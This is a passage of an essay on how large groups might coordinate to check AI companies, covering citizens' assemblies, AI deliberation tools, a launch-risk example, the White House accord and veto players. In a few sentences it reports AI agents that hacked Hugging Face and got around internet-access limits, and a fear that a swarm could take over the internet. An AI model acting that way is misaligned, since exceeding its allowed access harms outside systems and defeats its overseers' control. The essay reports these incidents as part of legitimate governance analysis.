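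None of these measures would do much for somebody who criticises an employer in public, as Jacob Coxon did. They mostly protect specific reports to officials or managers, and a confidential report doesn't create common knowledge among colleagues. They also work after the event, so an employee who loses her job may wait years for a court to rule that she was wrongly dismissed, and the court can't make other companies in the industry want to hire her.

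Lawmakers could go further and reward people for reporting. America's Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. A similar scheme would work for AI only where companies faced large fines, and the fines under SB 53 are small.

### Working out what to ask for

A group whose members are willing and unafraid still has to decide what it wants. In November 2024, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, held a workshop for people from campaign groups, unions, universities and government on how to counter the power of AI companies. Ibison reports in *AI and countervailing power in the UK* that the participants could not name a single, simple demand that would unite them. One participant contrasted this with the campaign for Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. Children's charities, bereaved families and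 victims of fraud had little in common, but they could all call for internet companies to have a duty of care.

Working out a demand takes time that most people won't spend, for the reasons Downs gave. A citizens' assembly avoids this problem by choosing a small number of people at random, usually paying them, and giving them experts to question. A member of an assembly of 100 has a real chance of affecting its decision, so she has a reason to study the subject. If each member spends 80 hours on it, the total is 8,000 hours, compared with 30 million if 3 million voters each spent ten.

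The best-known assembly considered Ireland's ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Its 99 citizens recommended a much more liberal law than most politicians had expected, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

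Assemblies have already discussed AI. In 2024, for example, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents for their views on it, but their recommendations were not binding. Small assemblies are also only a rough guide to what the public would think. Even a perfectly random sample of 99 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and real assemblies are less random because many people turn down the invitation.

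AI might let far more people take part. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reported experiments with the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group of about five wrote down an opinion on a question of British policy. A language model drafted several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system showed the group the drafts with the most predicted support, the members criticised the one they liked best, and the first model revised it.

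More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine was better than a professional mediator. The language model behind it is far weaker than those available now.

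A study by Andrew Konya and colleagues (2025) tested similar methods outside the laboratory. Between April and July 2024, about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peace campaigners used AI-assisted dialogues to agree on joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84 per cent of the participants on each side supported the final versions. This is impressive given the war, but peace campaigners are much readier to agree than most of their neighbours, and the world leaders were free to ignore the demands.

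### Agreement with nothing behind it

Peixoto (2025) argues in *The Algorithmic Hand* that reformers who want to use AI for public discussion ask how thousands of people could reason together, but seldom how the results would force anyone to act. He notes that most Americans already support background checks for all gun buyers and still don't have them. In Ireland, the referendum gave the assembly's proposals their force. Peixoto also gives the example of Rosa Parks, who helped end segregation on buses by refusing to give up her seat and would have achieved less by discussing segregation on a randomly selected panel.

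Peixoto wants to keep discussion. If software mobilises people without discussion, they can't tell who chose the target or why, and the result is hard to distinguish from manipulation. Ella Baker, a leading organiser in the civil rights movement, held many community meetings and used them to plan what people would do next.

He cites Gilens and Page, among others, to support the claim that American politicians respond to the wealthy instead of to majorities, but their data cannot establish this. His main point still fits the politics of AI. Large majorities want regulation but don't agree on a law, so they need discussion to settle on a demand and then some way to punish politicians who ignore it.

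He sketches three tools that might supply the pressure. The first would search legislative calendars and news coverage for the moments when pressure matters most, and estimate the effect of adding more. It might estimate, for example, that 5,000 more calls by Wednesday would raise an amendment's chance of passing from 32 to 47 per cent. The second would keep a verified record of who has made calls, knocked on doors or given money, so that people could see others doing their share. It might also set targets, such as 200 more calls by midnight to unlock a paid organiser. The third would look for unlikely allies. It might find, for example, that food campaigners and environmentalists who oppose waste want the same change to farm subsidies.

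Peixoto says none of these exists at scale. The predictions look especially doubtful, since few votes are similar enough to learn from, and opponents with the same software would soon make their own calls. The record of contributions would help against free riding, because colleagues could see who had helped a campaign, but it could make fear worse, because an employer could see the same thing if it got hold of the record. The record might also keep people at home, as news of a larger turnout seemed to do in Hong Kong.

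Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) presents early sketches of a wider set of tools. The table lists those most relevant to coordination.

| Tool | How it would work | Obstacle | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | AI interviews each member of a group, maps where they agree and disagree, and revises a proposal until most can accept it | Cost of discussion | Similar systems tested, including the Habermas Machine |
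| Automated negotiation | Each side has an AI delegate, and a neutral system hears from both in confidence and looks for a deal | Cost of bargaining | Mostly a design, though people could try simple versions now |
| Magic network | AI introduces people who would gain from knowing each other | Finding allies | Design |
| Easy arbitration | A neutral AI system gathers evidence, rules on a dispute and explains why | Fear that others will break an agreement | Design, though current models can do some of the steps |
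| Confidential monitoring | A trusted system inspects secret information and reveals only whether each side has kept its promise | Inability to check on rivals | Design, and it needs better security than exists |
| Structured transparency | Citizens can check what an institution is doing without seeing its legitimate secrets | Secrecy | Design |

Some of these tools would help large groups more than others. Fast facilitation and introductions would probably help the public most, because a few executives can already find each other and talk. Confidential monitoring would be more useful to the frontier developers. If a system could confirm that no company was training a model above an agreed size, without revealing anything else, a company willing to slow down would no longer have to take its rivals' word. That would solve an assurance problem among the developers, but only if they wanted it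 solved. The same privacy could also protect companies fixing prices or officers planning a coup.

Few people are building AI tools to help large groups act together. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* counts only a handful of projects and suggests that a few hundred people should work on them for now, because nobody yet knows which would be most useful. Companies may build some of the tools anyway, since businesses will pay for help with negotiation. There is less money in helping tenants or voters find one another. Without deliberate effort, the most powerful would get the best versions of these tools.

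Peixoto thinks control of a tool matters more than what it can do. In the early 1960s, white telephone operators in much of the American South monitored or refused calls from civil rights workers. The movement paid for special long-distance lines that bypassed the operators, and activists used them to report violence and call for help. Organisers rightly suspected that the FBI was tapping the lines, but they kept using them because they could still decide who had access, what information to share and which incidents needed a response. Peixoto worries that people who only follow an AI system's prompts would never learn to make such decisions.

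## Would stronger large groups make outcomes more stable?

Helping large groups act together is worthwhile only if they would use their strength well. No single work argues for the whole of the rebalancing claim, but several works supply parts of the argument, which fit together like this:

1. Almost nobody wants a catastrophe. This is the starting point of *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*.
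2. The people who decide how to develop AI keep much of the gain and bear little of the risk. Askell and colleagues say something similar about AI companies, which do not pay the full cost of unsafe products.
3. The people who bear most of the risk would choose more caution. Polls give this some support. Forethought, in its work on coordination tools, simply assumes that caution would be best for everyone together.
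4. Better coordination would let these people insist on caution. Forethought hopes its tools would help large groups avoid exploitation by small ones.

The online essay *The Choice Transition* adds a reason to think the result could last. Markets, arms races and the spread of ideas have shaped much of history without anyone choosing where they led. The essay describes a possible change after which people would choose where history leads. A person or coalition would need enough power, the foresight to see new forces emerging, concern for the distant future, and the ability to coordinate. It could then stop new forces from displacing it, so the change would probably be permanent.

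Many people with different values could bring this about together, for example in a democracy with well-informed voters. An immortal dictator could also do it, perhaps more easily, because he would not have to reconcile so many preferences. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* also concedes that the easy way to stop a society from destroying itself is to put a dictator or a misaligned AI in charge. Both essays express hope for something better, but they give a clearer explanation of why coordination matters than of why large groups should do it.

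### Who gains from a launch

An invented example shows the missing reason. A community of 1,000 people includes ten insiders at an AI company, who must decide whether to launch a new model. Launching brings a gain of 100, of which the insiders take 20 and the other 990 people share 80. It also carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 2,000, shared equally among all 1,000 people. The expected loss is therefore 200, of which the insiders bear 2 and everyone else bears 198. The table shows each group's expected net outcome at this risk and at two lower ones.

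| Chance of disaster | Ten insiders | Other 990 people | Whole community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +18 | −118 | −100 |
| 4.5% | +19.1 | −9.1 | +10 |
| 2% | +19.6 | +40.4 | +60 |

The insiders want to launch in all three cases. They would want to at any risk of disaster short of certainty, because together they gain 20 from launching and would lose 20 in a disaster.

If the launch needed the consent of the other 990, they would refuse whenever the risk was above about 4 per cent. This is slightly too cautious, since the whole community gains from a launch at any risk below 5 per cent. But at 4.5 per cent, the insiders could pay them 10 of their 20, and both sides would gain. At 10 per cent, no payment would be enough, because there is no overall gain to share. Requiring consent would therefore stop harmful launches and allow useful ones, as long as the two sides could bargain easily and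 trust each other to pay.

The 990 also need to know the risk. If they think it is 2 per cent when it is really 10, they expect to gain 80 and lose only 39.6, so they approve a launch that leaves them 118 worse off on average. Being better organised would not help them. An insider who knows the true figure has a reason to keep it quiet. A public that overestimates the risk, on the other hand, will block launches that would have helped it.

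The example also treats a disaster as a loss that money can cover. Nobody could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed everyone, so many people would probably insist on a lower risk than one based on these sums.

### People who would take the risk

Even if nobody wants a catastrophe, people may disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose a woman of 75 has a 30 per cent chance of dying in the next ten years, and her grandson has a 1 per cent chance. Faster AI development would cure whatever might kill them, but would bring a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody. The grandmother's chance of dying would fall by 20 percentage points, while her grandson's would rise by 9.

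*‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* lists this among the value differences that may be impossible to reconcile, because some people would gamble on faster medical research to save themselves or their families. Illness in the family can also lead people to different conclusions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure, but he still wants to slow AI development.

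Some of these conflicts could be settled by a bargain. The grandmother would lose less from a slowdown that exempted medical research, and she may care more about her grandson than about her own odds. Conflicts between countries or movements that each want to win are harder to settle. One reader of the essay asked why better coordination would not just produce a few factions, each peaceful internally but "at each other's throats". A country whose citizens act together very well can use that ability to fight a war. Rebalancing within countries or movements could therefore make outcomes less stable unless they could also reach agreements with each other more easily.

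### Could a few leaders settle it themselves?

Large groups may be unnecessary if almost nobody wants a catastrophe. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk while running companies that are racing to build it. They are rich, clever and well connected, and she questions whether they would really be unable to win over the other people they needed and work out how to check on each other if they decided together to pause. She also doubts that anyone has tried very hard to talk to China's leader.

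Olson's theory gives some reason to take her question seriously, since four people can bargain far more easily than four million. Events in the following months at least partly tested it.

Individual companies did pause some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face. In September it went further and suspended training with outside tools for its most capable models, because an agent had got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Each company acted alone, after problems with its own models, and decided when to start again. The pauses count against the excuse that competition makes all restraint impossible, but they were not the joint pause Grace had in mind.

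Amodei's essay in September came closer to proposing one. He wanted to slow down mainly because AI was speeding up its own development and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it making models safe. The table shows his three steps and what had come of them by early December.

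| Step | Who has to agree | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees | Each company, for itself | Anthropic's have started work, and OpenAI has let some in |
| Common safety standards and limits on the speed of development | Companies in democratic countries, with help from governments | A voluntary accord on safety controls, with no speed limit |
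| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States, China and others | Steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents |

More happened where fewer parties had to agree, as one would expect from a collective action problem. But the later steps would also require the companies to give up more, so the table doesn't show how much of the pattern is due to difficulty agreeing and how much to unwillingness.

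Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the other three leaders Grace named quickly supported Amodei in public, but this support meant less than it seemed to. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman had endorsed the full plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would do nothing about accidents inside a company, such as the one at OpenAI.

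Grace may be right that these leaders could arrange a joint pause if they all wanted one, but at least one of them, Amodei, does not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build it first and because people would lose its benefits. He wants Congress instead to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI can improve itself without people, and regulate the pace of the most advanced work.

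Governments are the other obstacle. Trump and Chinese state media had both dismissed the idea of a slowdown. The London think tank Chatham House describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible" because the American government can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has little reason to bind them by treaty, and because China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to secret models. Chatham House thinks serious international rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. The planned hotline suggests that this is slightly too pessimistic, though telling a rival about accidents is much easier than agreeing to slow down.

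### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its terms. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor are each to check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors is then to read their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

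The accord shows that a small group can agree quickly when its members meet in one room. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the terms they accepted include no penalties and no agency to supervise the accord. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor and can keep the findings secret. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

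The companies have since accepted some deadlines. On 3 December they agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to meet by then. These dates will make it easier to see who is late, but a company that misses one will pay no fine.

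In the launch example, the accord resembles a promise by the ten insiders to hire an auditor to measure the risk. If the auditor reports a 10 per cent risk, the insiders still gain from launching, and the other 990 people may never hear the figure. Independent directors might stop the launch, but while they answer to the company's owners, they have less reason to do so than the people who would bear the loss. The accord does leave open the possibility that Congress will turn these commitments into law.

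Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that outsiders can influence a company without formal power. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The recruits don't need to organize, since each takes the job they prefer. The account is flattering to Anthropic, and this kind of pressure works only while companies compete for people who care about safety.

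### When restraint is a cartel

An agreement among AI leaders could also make them richer at everybody else's expense. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would protect Anthropic from new companies that cannot afford to comply, and perhaps from openly released models. It also questions how independent the evaluators are. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The article also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

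In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but does not think the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

The same agreement can make people safer and companies richer. Suppose all the developers agree on a delay that spares the public 100 in expected losses but costs it 30 in higher prices. The public is 70 better off. But the developers would be just as happy to sign if the delay spared the public nothing, so their support isn't evidence that the delay makes the public safer. Someone who pays the higher prices needs a say in whether the extra safety is worth it.

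The danger of collusion is therefore a better argument for giving the public more power than for giving AI staff more power. Employees who own shares in a developer would also profit from a cartel. Even if they prefer safer models, they might side with their employers against customers and new competitors.

### Promises made under pressure

In the launch example, the insiders could win consent by giving up part of their gain. But once they have launched the model, they no longer need anyone's consent and may keep all of it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson studied a similar problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They asked why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who would use it to tax them.

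Their answer is that elites feared revolution, and giving people the vote was the only believable way to promise them future payments. Suppose the workers have a chance to overthrow the rich this year and would gain 50 over the next decade by doing so. The rich can afford to give them 20 in any one year. If the workers never expect to be this strong again, they expect to get 20 now and nothing later, so they revolt. If the rich instead give them the vote, and the workers use it to collect 10 a year for ten years, they get 100 and have no reason to revolt.

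Workers who will stay strong may not need the vote. If they expect a chance to revolt in one year out of three, they can expect three more payments of 20 over the following nine years. With the first payment, that makes 80, which is more than a revolution would bring. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this might explain why Germany, which had a very well-organised socialist movement, created a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote.

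If this argument is right, groups do best to use temporary strength to win lasting rights. Google's staff were strong in 2018 and won a promise about weapons, but the company dropped it in 2025. If AI is going to weaken the leverage of staff and citizens, a seat on a board or a legal right to refuse a launch would be more useful to them than another promise.

Good evidence supports one link in the argument. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. Farm labourers in southern and eastern England had rioted in 1830 and 1831, between two general elections. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. In 1831 the existing voters, a small and fairly wealthy group, were more likely to elect reformers where more riots had happened nearby.

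However, the rioters themselves won very little. The Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men and left out about four in five adult men. The courts sent nearly 500 rioters to Australia as convicts. The study is about people with influence who felt threatened, so it does not show what a large group can win by organising peacefully. It also does not show that extending the vote prevented a revolution. Fear was probably not the only motive for such reforms. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many among the elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then spend less on favours and more on public goods such as clean water.

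Rights last longer than promises, but they can also disappear when nobody with power defends them. After the American Civil War, Black men in the South gained the vote, and federal troops helped protect it. The last troops gave up that role in 1877, and over the following decades southern states took the vote away from most Black men.

### Who can say no, and to what?

Needing somebody else's consent can make a ruler more trustworthy. After the revolution of 1688, English kings could no longer raise taxes or ignore debts without Parliament's consent. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this reassured lenders. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the borrowing helped pay for a long war against France. But interest rates stayed high for decades, so lenders may not have been very reassured at first. Parliament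 also was not a large, weak group, because it represented landowners and merchants, many of whom had money to lend.

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a policy can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argued that policy tends to change less when there are more veto players and when they disagree more. He called this policy stability, which is different from a stable outcome because a dangerous policy can also be hard to change.

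The effect of adding veto players depends on what happens without agreement. An American company can usually launch a model unless a law forbids it. If such a law needs the House, the Senate and the president, and each has an even chance of agreeing, independently of the others, it passes one time in eight. Giving a fourth body a veto over legislation would cut this to one in sixteen, which would mostly help the developers, even if that body represented the public. But a data centre often needs permission from local officials, so a veto there stops the project. If the aim is more caution, large groups need the power to block the risky act itself or to get a law passed.

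Vetoes can also make a political system more brittle. Tsebelis suggested that governments unable to change policy are more likely to fall, and that in presidential systems this can endanger the whole regime. If AI caused a sudden crisis and dozens of groups had to approve every response, a country might turn to a leader who promised to act without their approval.

### Organised groups that block change

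Mancur Olson gave a related warning in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He had argued in 1965 that most large groups never organise, but he now argued that countries which stay peaceful for a long time gradually accumulate organised groups anyway, most of them narrow. These groups seek a bigger share of what the country produces and slow down new technology that would threaten it.

Olson reasoned that a group that earns 1 per cent of a country's income bears about 1 per cent of any damage it does to the economy, so it can profit from a policy that costs the country almost $100 for every $1 the group gains. A group that earns half of the country's income would stop when the cost approached $2 for every $1 it gained. Olson called such broad groups "encompassing". He expected a union confederation that covered most workers, as in Sweden, to behave more responsibly than a union for a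 single craft.

Olson thought this helped to explain why West Germany and Japan grew so fast after the Second World War, since dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many of their old organisations. Britain, which had kept its own, grew more slowly. The comparison gives his view some support, but West Germany and Japan also had more to rebuild and could copy technology that richer countries already used.

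The warning applies to some groups more than others. The public as a whole is about as encompassing as a group can be, so it has reason to weigh both the benefits and the dangers of AI. But the parts of the public that organise most easily are narrower. A profession might use safety as an excuse to get a competing medical AI banned, which would harm patients. Homeowners who block a data centre may just move it to a place with weaker rules. If rebalancing mostly helps groups like these, countries could end up with fewer of AI's benefits and the same risk of catastrophe.

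### More people deciding alone

Spreading power more widely can also make a disaster more likely if it lets each person act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagined scientists who have accidentally created an airborne version of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery. Even if most of them would keep it secret, one who misjudges the danger can publish it.

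In a hypothetical version for AI, nine developers each judge whether a type of model is safe to launch. All of them want to serve the public's interests, but each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

| Who has to favour the launch | Chance that a harmful launch goes ahead | Chance that a useful launch goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One developer who decides for all | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of the nine | 61% | Almost 100% |
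| At least five of the nine | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| All nine | One in a billion | 39% |

With the same nine developers, a harmful launch is far more likely if any of them can go ahead alone than if all must consent. Requiring everyone's consent also blocks most useful launches, which is another form of Olson's worry. A majority vote comes close to the best result for both harmful and useful launches, but only if the developers' mistakes are independent. If all nine rely on the same faulty safety test, they will make the same mistake, and a vote will be no better than one developer's judgement.

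Openly releasing the most powerful models would let many more people use them, and might weaken the companies that now control them. But it would not give anyone a say over what the others did. Anyone could misuse such a model without asking, and nobody could recall the copies. Rebalancing in the sense of the launch example means giving the 990 a joint decision on whether to go ahead, and enough power to stop a developer who tries to ignore them.
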